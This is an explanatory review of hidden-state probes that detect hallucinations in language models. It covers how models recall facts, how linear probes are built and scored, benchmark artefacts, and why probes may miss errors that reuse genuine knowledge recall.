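# Hidden-state probes for detecting hallucinations, and their limits when errors reuse genuine knowledge recall

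## How a language model recalls a fact and how a probe reads its states

Language models sometimes give fluent but false answers, which researchers call hallucinations. One way to catch them is with a hallucination probe, a small classifier that estimates whether an answer is false from the numbers the model computes while it handles the question, instead of from the text it writes. The probe adds little computation, because the model computes those numbers anyway, and it needs neither a search engine nor a second model. It does need access to the model's internals, which outsiders lack for most commercial systems. Many studies find that probes catch a good share of errors, but it is less clear what the probes respond to, and that determines which errors they will miss.

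*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a pair of prompts. It treats "Chicago" as a correct completion of "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and an incorrect completion of "Barack Obama was born in the city of", where the right answer is Honolulu. Yet both completions could have the same origin, because "Obama" and "Chicago" occur together very often in the model's training text. Given a third prompt, "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", a model that has stored nothing about Johnston may still produce "Portland", simply because a city name has to come next. These completions are illustrations, not recorded outputs, and the first prompt would be more accurate with "taught" in place of "studied", since Obama took his degrees in New York and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and taught law in Chicago.

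Both the Portland answer and the birthplace answer are false. Whether a probe can catch both depends on how the model arrives at them.

### From text to hidden states

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B, which many of these experiments use, has 32 layers and vectors of roughly 4,000 numbers.

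Each layer has two parts. Attention lets one position in the text take in information from earlier positions. It consists of several "heads", and each head computes its own weights for how much every earlier position contributes. The other part, a feed-forward network usually known as the MLP, works on each position separately. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the result for token i after layer ℓ as

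x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ),

where a is what attention adds and m is what the MLP adds. The vector x(i, ℓ) is the hidden state of that token at that layer. After the final layer the model converts the hidden state at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and it picks the next token from those probabilities. Under greedy decoding it always takes the most probable one.

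A position in the text never receives information from later positions. The hidden state at "Obama" is therefore identical in "Barack Obama taught in the city of" and "Barack Obama was born in the city of", which differ only after that word. A classifier that reads only that state cannot separate the true answer from the false one.

### Three steps of recall

Most later work on factual recall starts from Geva and colleagues' account. They used prompts that name a subject ("Beats Music") and a relation ("is owned by") and leave the model to fill in the attribute ("Apple"). They took about 1,200 such prompts for each of two older models, GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), and kept only those the model completed correctly. With their main tool, attention knockout, they cut the attention links between chosen positions over a few neighbouring layers and measured how far the probability of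 the answer fell.

Recall begins with subject enrichment, in which the early MLP layers write information about the subject into the hidden state at its last token. Geva and colleagues translated hidden states into vocabulary tokens to see what information they contained. For "Iron Man", the top-scoring tokens in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens at the subject's last position also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off the early MLPs reduced that share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

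Next, information about the relation moves to the last prompt token, the position just before the answer begins. Blocking that position's attention to the words outside the subject lowered the answer's probability by 35 to 45%. Blocking its attention to the subject also lowered the probability, but at later layers.

The attribute then moves from the enriched subject to the last prompt token, mostly through attention heads in the upper layers. Blocking attention to the subject at this stage lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. In 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, the final answer was already the top token in at least one attention update to the last position. The same attribute ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so the heads select it from many attributes rather than copying the top-ranked token.

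Cheang and colleagues give a shorter account: early layers enrich the subject, middle layers carry the subject's information to the last prompt token, and upper layers extract the answer. This omits the earlier step in which the relation's information moves to that token, which matters for the Obama pair because only "born in" could steer the extraction towards Honolulu. If the stored link to Chicago is strong enough, the same process may produce Chicago for either prompt.

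Newer experiments support the order of events. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, copied the last token's hidden state from one prompt into another and observed the resulting answer. When the receiving prompt was "the capital of France", a state copied from a prompt about France's language could change the answer to "French", which shows that the copied relation determined the answer. A state copied from a prompt about Japan's capital could change it to "Tokyo", which shows that the copied subject did. In Llama-3-8B, the relation determined the answer from about layer 10 and the subject only from about layer 20, and the three other models showed the same order. Information about the subject was available much earlier at the subject's own token, where swapping the state changed the answer in 90 to 100% of early-layer trials.

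The stored fact is much harder to locate. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) froze the subject's hidden state at one layer and fed it to all later ones. Llama 3.1 8B needed on average fewer than five of its 32 layers before the frozen state sufficed for a correct answer, and Qwen3 8B needed about eight of 36. But retrieval involved several layers, often with gaps between them, and in about 80% of cases the researchers could force the model to reach the same answer through a different, deeper set of layers. It is unknown whether models use these alternative layers in normal operation.

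Recall also varies with architecture. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed the role of early MLPs in GPT and Llama models but found that early attention contributed more in Qwen-based ones, although one of their three tests did not show it clearly. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, report in their review of the field that several mechanisms contribute to an answer and their effects add up. The three steps are therefore best treated as a rough description. More importantly for hallucinations, Geva, Hochman and Choe and their colleagues all based their findings on correct answers, so none of this work establishes what happens inside a model when the answer is false.

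### Building a linear probe

The commonest probe is linear. It takes one hidden state h and computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b),

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, b is a constant, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output p is the estimated probability that the answer is false. Suppose that hidden states had only two numbers, and take h = (2, −1), w = (0.8, 0.5) and b = −0.1. Then w·h + b = 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 1, and p is about 0.73. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a state lies along it. For a model with 4,000-number states the probe has about 4,001 adjustable values, against billions in the model itself.

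To build a probe, researchers first have the model answer questions with known answers. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) used the trivia collection TriviaQA, among other datasets, and marked an answer correct if it contained the reference answer as a string. When the wording of answers varies more, researchers often ask another language model to judge them. They usually discard refusals at this point. The labels apply only to the model that gave the answers, since another model would get different questions wrong.

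The builder then runs each question, with or without its answer, through the model and saves the hidden state at a chosen token and layer. Standard logistic regression finds the w and b that best fit the labels, while the language model's weights stay fixed. For TriviaQA, Mrykhin and Malykh fitted the probe on 10,000 questions, used another 1,000 to choose the layer and kept 17,944 for the test. Separate sets matter because the best test score among 36 layers is partly due to luck. The best layers were usually between the middle and the end of the network, with a median of layer 25 of 36 for Qwen3 8B.

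The only labels are "true" and "false". The regression will use any regularity in the hidden states that helps predict these labels, whether or not that regularity is about truth.

### Scoring a detector

Take four answers with invented scores, where a higher score means more suspicious.

| Prompt | Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama taught in the city of | Chicago | true | 0.20 |
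| The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is | German | true | 0.40 |
| Barack Obama was born in the city of | Chicago | false | 0.30 |
| Brenda Johnston was born in the city of | Portland | false | 0.90 |

A user must choose a threshold to act on the scores. Sensitivity is the share of false answers the detector flags, and specificity is the share of true answers it does not flag. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags only Portland, so sensitivity is 1/2 and specificity is 2/2. At 0.25, it flags both false answers and the true answer about Merkel, so sensitivity rises to 2/2 and specificity falls to 1/2.

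AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen false answer scores higher than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The two false and two true answers in the table make four pairs. The false answer "Portland" scores higher than both true answers, and the birthplace error scores higher than one of them, so the AUROC is 3/4.

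That 0.75 is an average of two cases. Against the same true answers, the detector has an AUROC of 1 on the Portland error and 0.5 on the birthplace error. If there were nine Portland errors for every birthplace error, the overall AUROC would be 0.95, but the detector would still do no better than guessing on famous people's birthplaces.

### What a probe can read, and where

Hidden states are one of three kinds of signal in common use. Another is attention weights, particularly those from the last prompt token to the subject. In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) assembled more than 40,000 prompts and found that Llama-2 models were more often right when they attended strongly to the words that constrain the answer, such as the subject's name. Their SAT Probe predicts errors from these attention patterns.

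The remaining signal is the probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, either averaged over the answer or taken from the least likely token. It needs no training, but a low probability may only mean that the same fact could be worded in several ways.

If recall works as described above, then when the model has stored a lot about a subject, the enriched state should hold a lot of information, attention to the subject should be strong, and probability should be concentrated on a few candidates. A false answer that comes from a strong association could produce the same three signals.

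Researchers must also choose which token's hidden state to probe. At the subject's last token, the state contains the result of enrichment, so it roughly indicates how much the model has stored about the subject. It may contain nothing about the question, as with the Obama pair. If the relation comes before the subject, as in "The name of the father of Barack Obama is", the state can reflect the relation too. The state cannot reflect the answer in either case, because the answer does not exist yet.

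The last prompt token has access to the whole question, and by the upper layers its state encodes the model's choice of the answer's first token. The probe's layer makes a large difference. In Agarwal's measurements, the relation already controls the last token's state at layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, but the subject does not yet, so a probe at that depth may mostly pick up what kind of question it is. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) also object, in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, that a probe at this position must give the same score to every answer sampled for a question, even when some are true and others false. This matters less under greedy decoding, where the prompt determines the answer.

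Once the model has written its answer, a probe can read the hidden state of an answer token, which reflects both the question and the words produced. Orgad and colleagues located the answer tokens within longer responses, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On TriviaQA with Mistral-7b-instruct, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.85 at the exact answer, compared with 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.71 at the last token of the response. The best token-score baseline reached 0.75.

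The answer token carries more than one kind of extra information. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 12 models, then stopped all later tokens from attending to the question's key words. This flipped the probe's prediction for some answers but hardly changed it for others. Predictions in the second group also held when the researchers deleted the question and ran the answer alone through the model, so the probe must have relied on something in the answer itself. The answers whose predictions depended on the question were more accurate and tended to concern better-known subjects. Luo and colleagues did not sort errors by cause, but their result suggests that for a mistake about the birthplace of someone as well known as Obama, the probe would depend mainly on information flowing from the question, which recall also depends on.

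### Two readings of a probe that works

A probe that scores 0.85 on new questions may suggest that the model's hidden states encode whether its answer is true. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models do encode information about the truthfulness of their own outputs. But because their probes carried over only between tasks that call for similar skills, they describe several distinct notions of truth. On this reading, the probe detects falsehood, or at least falsehood of a certain kind.

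Cheang and colleagues explain the same successes differently, arguing that hidden states mainly show whether the model is drawing on stored knowledge. Answers that don't draw on stored knowledge are usually wrong, so on any test where most errors come from ignorance, a detector of missing knowledge will look like a detector of falsehood. Even Orgad and colleagues similarly interpret the strong signal right after the question as information about the model's general ability to answer.

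The way linear probes work makes this second reading plausible. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compared hidden states for true and false answers in three models and three datasets. A single direction, the difference between the average "false" state and the average "true" state, gave an AUROC of 0.83 on its own, and removing it lowered the AUROC to 0.50. Logistic regression on the full state reached 0.95. The models read these answers rather than generating them, so the high figures do not carry over directly to a model's own mistakes. Still, the direction depends on which false answers are averaged. If most of those in a training set are of the Portland kind, the difference between the averages will largely be the difference between having knowledge and lacking it.

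The two readings lead to the same prediction for Brenda Johnston but different predictions for Obama's birthplace. If probes detect falsehood, they should give "born in Chicago" a higher hallucination score than "taught in Chicago". If they detect missing knowledge, they should give both about the same low score. Cheang and colleagues call errors like the birthplace one associated hallucinations and errors like the Portland one unassociated hallucinations. They distinguish the two by blocking attention from the subject and measuring how much the model's prediction shifts. An AUROC near 0.5 on associated hallucinations would support the recall reading for that probe. A somewhat higher AUROC would be harder to interpret, because it could come from a weak signal of correctness or from small remaining differences in how strongly the model draws on stored knowledge.

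## Benchmark studies: how well probes detect errors of all kinds taken together

Most benchmark studies pool all false answers and report a single AUROC, without separating errors by cause. Hidden-state probes often score above 0.9, well ahead of most other methods. But the same type of probe can score above 0.9 in one study and close to 0.5 in another, sometimes on questions from the same benchmark. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether the model wrote the answers itself or only read answers supplied with the benchmark.

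### SAPLMA and the negation problem

Azaria and Mitchell introduced SAPLMA, an early and much-copied probe, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They trained this classifier to separate true statements from false ones using a language model's hidden states, and concluded that the states carry signals of truth and falsehood. Later studies often use SAPLMA as a baseline, but some implement it as a small neural network and others as the linear probe described earlier.

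Levinstein and Herrmann found that SAPLMA's accuracy fell to chance on negated sentences (discussed in Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025, *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*). The classifier may have learned something like "true and contains no negation", which matches truth when none of the test sentences are negated. A high score on sentences that resemble the training set therefore cannot show which of the two properties a probe has learned. The newer results raise the same question about properties other than negation.

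### Scores on supplied answers

Many benchmarks include true and false answers to each question. Researchers can have the model read these answers instead of writing its own, and train the probe on its hidden state at the end of each one. This is convenient because the labels are known in advance and researchers can make exactly half the answers false.

Lee and colleagues took this approach with Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on three datasets: 4,135 answers from TruthfulQA, whose false answers imitate common human misconceptions; 20,000 dialogue responses from HaluEval; and 5,848 from FaithDial, another dialogue collection. Across the nine combinations of model and dataset, logistic regression averaged 0.952 and SAPLMA, built as a two-layer neural network, averaged 0.919. Methods that need no labelled examples stayed between 0.50 and 0.66. None of a dozen more elaborate designs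 improved on logistic regression. Scores also rose with model size. On TruthfulQA, they went from 0.865 for a model with half a billion parameters to 0.979 for Llama-3.1-70B.

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, obtained similar figures on cheap hardware. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, here four, which lets a model of this size fit on an 8 GB graphics card. Aiersilan tested chat versions of the same three model families on 400 items from each of four datasets. Linear probes scored 0.904 to 0.915 on TruthfulQA, 0.921 to 0.960 on FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia), 0.997 to 0.998 on HaluEval's question-answering part, and 0.998 to 1.000 on a synthetic set of simple facts. Probing evidently still works after quantization, but it is unclear whether quantization lowers the scores, because there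 was no full-precision comparison.

The nearly perfect scores warrant some caution. Each test set held only about 80 items, and Aiersilan reported the best layer for each combination. The synthetic set draws on 78 facts (30 capitals, 20 chemical symbols, 20 authors and 8 planets) but contains 200 true items, so many facts must repeat. Aiersilan split the items by class, not by fact, so most of the test facts probably also appeared in the training data.

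Two sampling-based methods did very badly in the same experiment, with neither exceeding an AUROC of 0.541 on any dataset. INSIDE drew ten answers from the model and measured how widely their hidden states were spread, while self-consistency drew five and measured how far they agreed. Aiersilan explains that both methods use only the answers the model generates from the question, and never the supplied answer. When a question appears once with a true answer and once with a false one, both items get much the same score, so the AUROC has to be near 0.5. The probe's lead of roughly 0.4 is therefore almost no evidence of how the methods would compare on answers the model had written.

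### What the wording gives away

A probe that reads a supplied answer can learn from its style instead of its truth. ChatGPT generated the answer pairs in HaluEval, for example, and a probe could tell them apart by style if the false answers are written differently from the true ones. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, argue that much of the field's reported progress comes from such artefacts. They compared 22 detection methods on six datasets, using Llama-3.3-70B on all six and 11 other models on a few. Six of the methods were their own, including DRIFT, a linear probe on the changes in hidden states between upper layers, so they were comparing their own work with the methods they criticised.

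Their control, TxtEmb, uses no model. It measures how similar two answer texts are in their words, giving rare words more weight. It scored 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical ones and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute a detector's score to the artefact if it is within 0.05 of the control's score.

The control's score of 0.98 undermines other studies less than it seems to, because the formula compares the hallucinated answer with the reference answer, and a probe could do the same only if the model had read both. Hussain and Kantarcioglu state that four of their datasets put both answers into the prompt, but Aiersilan showed the model one candidate at a time. A fairer control for that set-up would be a classifier trained on the words of single answers. Lee and colleagues checked answer length, which gave an AUROC of at most 0.61. They also shifted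 Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states along the direction they had found, which made the model less truthful on multiple-choice questions, while removing the direction made it more truthful. These effects would be unlikely if the direction encoded only style.

On HaluEval, though, one of Aiersilan's results suggests that probes may be detecting a surface cue. The spread of attention in the first layer separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941. The model can hardly have recalled anything about the subject that early in the network. HaluEval's questions come with a passage of evidence, and Aiersilan suggests that attention is more concentrated when the passage supports the answer. Words shared by the passage and the answer might be enough to produce that effect. The first-layer signal disappeared on the datasets without such a passage.

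The best evidence in *PARALLAX* comes from a repeated test of DRIFT on HaluEval. DRIFT scored 0.96 on the benchmark's supplied answers, but only 0.62 when Hussain and Kantarcioglu reran it on freshly generated ones.

Two of the six datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, were meant to avoid this problem. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe them as live generation, in which the model responds freely and its response is labelled afterwards. SAPLMA and DRIFT both reached about 0.91 on HaluBench with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 over the twelve models. But the tested models probably did not write these answers either. The paper lists a single balance for HaluBench, 250 true and 250 false answers, whereas twelve models writing their own answers would have made different numbers of mistakes. RAGTruth's labels come from human annotators who judged specific responses by older models, such as Llama-2.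 Most likely, every model read the same stored answers, in which case 0.91 is another score on supplied answers. The wording of the answers may also help the probes, since the text-only control reaches 0.77 on HaluBench in the main results, although a diagram in the same paper puts it at about 0.50.

The reported results contain other inconsistencies. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their results include 0.78 for one of their own methods and 0.39 for a baseline. They call several label-free methods near chance on HaluBench, yet three of these have an AUROC of 0.67. INSIDE did score 0.50 there, as Aiersilan's argument implies for a method without access to the stored answer. DRIFT's score on medical questions is 0.55 in the main results and 0.89 in a table of verification checks.

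Nor do the three studies agree about SAPLMA on benchmarks they share.

| Study | Version of SAPLMA | TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | two-layer network | 0.90 | 0.93 (dialogue, Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Aiersilan | linear probe | 0.91 | 0.998 (questions, Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | linear probe | 0.66 | 0.54 (questions, Llama-3.3-70B) |

Quantization cannot explain the gap, because Aiersilan also used four-bit models. The difference in prompts might explain it, if Hussain and Kantarcioglu's prompts did contain both answers. The hidden state at the end of such a prompt would reflect both answers together, but this explanation is a guess. *PARALLAX* is useful as a warning about benchmarks but much less useful as a ranking of methods.

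### Why a model's own errors are a different problem

Suppose a researcher gives a model the sentence "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago". If the model can recall Honolulu, its hidden state at "Chicago" may reflect a conflict between the city it predicted and the city in the text, and a probe can learn to recognise that conflict. If the model instead completes the sentence itself with "Chicago", its recall favoured Chicago in this case, so there may be no conflict for the probe to detect.

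A probe tested on supplied answers can therefore use all of the model's knowledge, including on questions the model would have answered correctly. When the model generates the answers itself, the false ones are by definition those that its knowledge failed to prevent. This would also explain why Lee and colleagues' scores rose with model size, since a larger model has learned more of the right answers to compare with a false one.

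In a small test, Lee and colleagues checked whether a detector built on supplied answers also works on answers the model writes itself. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered TruthfulQA's questions, giving 447 true and 370 false answers. Their probe had reached 0.943 on supplied answers. When they used the average difference in hidden states between supplied true and false answers to score the model's own answers, the AUROC was 0.477, close to chance. The same difference computed from the model's own answers was nearly at a right angle to the first (cosine −0.095). This rules out reusing a detector built on supplied answers for the model's own, at least for this model and dataset. Lee and colleagues report no score for a probe trained on the model's own answers, so its errors may still be detectable. Orgad and colleagues did train on self-generated answers and reached 0.85 on TriviaQA, as described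 earlier.

In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues tested probes on tasks in which a model's text must agree with material it has been given. They marked errors both in text the model had written and in reference texts that people had edited to contain mistakes. The probes detected hallucinations reliably on data like their training data, but did poorly when trained on the edited mistakes and tested on the model's own.

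### Probes on long texts that models wrote themselves

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) report the most extensive results in this group on self-generated text. They had five models write long, detailed answers about specialised topics, famous people, court cases and scholarly references. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer (names, dates, places, citations) and searched the web for evidence about them. In one answer about the US Supreme Court case *Riley v. California*, Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct citation but the wrong date for the shooting and a victim's name that the sources contradict.

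A linear probe near the end of the network scored every token as the model wrote it, and each entity took the highest score among its tokens. The researchers trained the probes for their two main models on about 25,000 labelled texts from all five models. They compared the probes with perplexity and entropy, which are calculated from token probabilities, and with semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. The table gives AUROC for the linear probe and for the best of these three uncertainty measures.

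| Test set | Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | Best baseline | Probe, Llama-3.3-70B | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.854 | 0.760 | 0.867 | 0.714 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.856 | 0.665 | 0.873 | 0.647 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.918 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 0.842 |
| MATH (mathematical solutions) | 0.845 | 0.852 | 0.864 | 0.793 |

The training data contained no medical answers from HealthBench, so the result there is good evidence that the probes generalize beyond their training prompts. It is also better evidence for probing in general than any score on answers supplied to the model. But label-free methods look much stronger when the model writes the answers itself. On TriviaQA with the smaller model, plain entropy beat the linear probe.

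It is harder to say whether these probes detect falsehood. Obeso and colleagues counted an entity as hallucinated if the search contradicted it or found too little information about it. The second rule makes the label depend on how well documented a detail is, and models generally learn less about poorly documented things, so a probe that only detected missing knowledge would do well on these labels. The labels are also noisy: a human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of a sample of 50 entities. In a test with planted errors, the labelling process found 729 of the 904 errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

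The MATH result is the best evidence that the probes detect more than unfamiliar names. A wrong solution to a math problem usually contains no invented entity, yet the probes detected wrong solutions with an AUROC of about 0.85. Obeso and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the probes detect a broader signal of correctness. The signal could equally be uncertainty, since semantic entropy did slightly better with the smaller model. The probes may also be benefiting from differences in solution length. The researchers scored each solution by its highest-scoring token, so longer solutions have more chances of a high score, and harder problems may well lead to longer solutions.

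Obeso and colleagues also tried a stronger version, which adds small trainable matrices (LoRA adapters) to the layers below the probe. It raised the AUROC on LongFact to 0.894 and 0.905 for the two models. The adapters change the hidden states, so this version no longer measures only the original model. Without a penalty for altering the model's output, the smaller model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. With a suitable penalty, accuracy was 71.2% and the AUROC was still 0.890.

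These probes also worked on text written by other models. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on the reading model's own text, so the signal cannot depend entirely on how the writing model produced the error. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes mostly capture features of factuality that models share. Another possibility is that models trained on similar data have similar gaps in their knowledge, so a detail one model has to invent is also unfamiliar to another.

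The scores are still modest in practice. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the supported entities, the linear probe caught 59% of the hallucinated ones in LongFact with the smaller model and 65% with the larger one. The adapters raised these rates to 68% and 72%. Obeso and colleagues also let a probe interrupt the model and replace its answer with "I don't know" whenever a token scored too high. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B normally attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Interruptions raised its accuracy on the questions it still answered, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers.

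### Transfer between datasets

A probe that detects a general mark of falsehood should work on new datasets without retraining, but the results are mostly poor. Even in Obeso and colleagues' work, probes trained on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long texts than probes trained on long texts, though the drop was less than 0.05 when probes trained on long texts were tested on short answers.

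Lee and colleagues compared the average difference between true and false states across their three datasets. These directions had little in common, with a cosine of about 0.12, where 1 would mean the same direction. Probes adapted to a new dataset with 500 examples reached an average AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.93 for probes trained on that dataset. Lee and colleagues suggest that each dataset contains its own type of hallucination. To support this, they split TruthfulQA into halves with different topics and found a cosine of 0.85 between the two. But the same people wrote both halves, using the same method for false answers, so this result fits equally well with the explanation that the datasets differ in how they were made.

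Dubanowska and colleagues found a clear case of a shortcut in RAGTruth. In this dataset, chat models answer questions from documents, write summaries, or turn structured records into prose, and annotators mark whatever the source material does not support. These errors conflict with a text the model was given, so they differ from failures to recall a fact, but the case shows how a detector can score well for the wrong reason.

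The leading method was ReDeEP, which compares a model's attention to the source with the contribution of its MLPs. For Llama-2 7B, its AUROC was 0.73 overall, but 0.64 for questions, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for structured records. The overall figure was higher than any of the task scores because about 86% of the responses based on structured records contained a hallucination, compared with roughly half of the others. Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that labels every response to a structured record false and every other response true. It scored 0.71, about the same as the published result for SAPLMA (0.70). Hidden states contain the information needed for this shortcut, since a linear probe could identify the structured-record task with an AUROC of 1.0.

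The rule's AUROC comes from differences in hallucination rates between tasks. For Llama-3 8B, the rates are 88% for structured records, 52% for questions and 22% for summaries. With 100 responses from each task, 162 responses would be false, 88 of them from structured records, and 138 would be true, 12 of them from structured records. The rule would flag 88 of the 162 false responses (54%) and leave 126 of the 138 true ones (91%) unflagged. The AUROC of a yes-or-no detector is the average of these two percentages, here about 0.73. Within any one task, the rule gives every response the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

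Simple logistic regression on hidden states did somewhat better than the rule. It scored 0.80 overall and between 0.64 and 0.69 on the separate tasks, so it had learned something beyond the type of task. Little of that carried over to SQuAD, another question-answering dataset, where logistic regression trained on RAGTruth scored 0.51 and SAPLMA scored 0.55. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's much lower result for SAPLMA on RAGTruth, 0.46, may have a related cause. They describe their sample as news and questions, so it may have left out the structured records, which would have removed the shortcut.

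### Which errors a single score counts

RAGTruth shows that pooling can produce a score that doesn't hold for any part of the data. Pooling can also hide a group of errors that the detector misses, as in the earlier example of the Portland and birthplace errors.

Obeso and colleagues' linear probe scored 0.87 on LongFact with the larger model. That score is consistent with 0.87 on both kinds of error, but also with 0.95 on unassociated hallucinations and 0.50 on associated ones, if associated ones made up 18% of the total. Nobody has sorted the underlying errors into these two kinds.

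The mix of error types in a benchmark seems to affect a probe's score. One of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own methods samples ten answers and trains a probe on how much the hidden states vary between them. It had an AUROC of 0.82 on HaluBench but 0.27 on TruthfulQA, so it usually ranked the true answers there as more suspicious than the false ones. They attribute this to TruthfulQA's errors being popular myths, which the model repeats with little variation. The explanation is plausible, though the exact numbers are somewhat doubtful because their other figures are inconsistent. A benchmark with similar numbers of both kinds of error could give this method a score near 0.5, even though it responded strongly to each.

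## Causal interventions: which errors use the same recall path as correct answers

An answer's text doesn't show what caused it, because "Chicago" and "Portland" are equally plausible birthplaces. Cheang and colleagues therefore sorted errors by how much the prediction shifts when the model cannot attend to the subject. They compared the hidden states behind each kind of error with those behind correct answers, and concluded that errors that depend heavily on the subject come from the same internal steps as correct answers.

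### The prompts

Cheang and colleagues took facts about people from Wikidata, a public database, and turned each into an unfinished sentence. The templates were "The name of the father of [subject] is", the same sentence with "mother" or "spouse" in place of "father", and "The birth date of [subject] is". They ran the 12,293 prompts through Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 with greedy decoding.

They left out relations that a model can often guess from a name, such as citizenship, and relations whose answers come at several levels of detail, such as a place given as a city, state or country. The Obama birthplace prompt therefore illustrates their argument but is not the kind of question they tested.

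A program marked each answer by extracting the name or date and comparing it with Wikidata. If the two did not match, another language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, marked the answer as correct or incorrect.

### Measuring dependence on the subject

Cheang and colleagues ran each prompt a second time with attention to the subject's tokens blocked, so that the model had to complete "The name of the father of … is" without the name. Call the next-token probabilities P in the normal run and Q in the blocked run. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence measures how far apart they are:

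JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = (P + Q)/2,

where KL(P‖M) is the sum over all tokens t of P(t) · log₂(P(t)/M(t)). The result is 0 if blocking the subject changes nothing and 1 if P and Q have no possible token in common. Suppose that only two names are possible. If the block moves their probabilities from 80% and 20% to 20% and 80%, the divergence is 0.28. If it moves them from 60% and 40% to 40% and 60%, the divergence is only 0.03.

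Cheang and colleagues used the average divergence over all correct answers as the cut-off. They classed wrong answers with a higher divergence as associated hallucinations and the rest as unassociated.

| Category | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations make up 16% of the errors for Llama and 14% for Mistral, but these shares depend on the cut-off. An error counts as associated if it depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does. Many correct answers must fall below that average, about half of them if the values are spread symmetrically, so an unassociated hallucination can depend on the subject as much as many correct answers do. Cheang and colleagues report results for this cut-off only, so it is unclear how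 much the later comparisons would change with a stricter or looser one.

The measure also can't distinguish recalling facts about a subject from inferring an answer from the subject's name. A model with no stored facts about a person called Giuseppe Ferraro could still answer that his father was a Ferraro with an Italian first name. Blocking the subject would change that answer a great deal, even though the model had recalled nothing about the man. If many errors were of this kind, associated hallucinations should be common for obscure people too. The popularity figures below show that they are rare for such people, so inference from names is probably a minor factor.

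### Interventions at each step of recall

Cheang and colleagues next tested the three steps of recall separately in each category. They replaced the subject's hidden states with corrupted versions, one layer at a time. They also blocked attention from the last prompt token to the subject over five neighbouring layers, and corrupted the last prompt token's states. Each time, they measured the JS divergence between the normal and altered predictions.

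For correct answers, interventions had the largest effects when applied to the subject's states in early layers, attention in middle layers and the last token's states in late layers, as in Geva and colleagues' work. The pattern was much the same for associated hallucinations, but the effects were weaker for unassociated ones.

The attention result is unsurprising because attention blocking also determined the labels. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and present the two corruption tests as independent confirmation.

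Those tests are only partly independent. In all four templates, only the word "is" follows the subject, so information about the subject can reach the answer only through attention from "is" to the subject's tokens. Corrupting the subject's early states and blocking attention to them both keep that information from reaching the last position, so an answer that changes under one intervention will usually change under the other. The more informative result is that the effects appear at similar layers for associated hallucinations and correct answers, which the labels don't guarantee.

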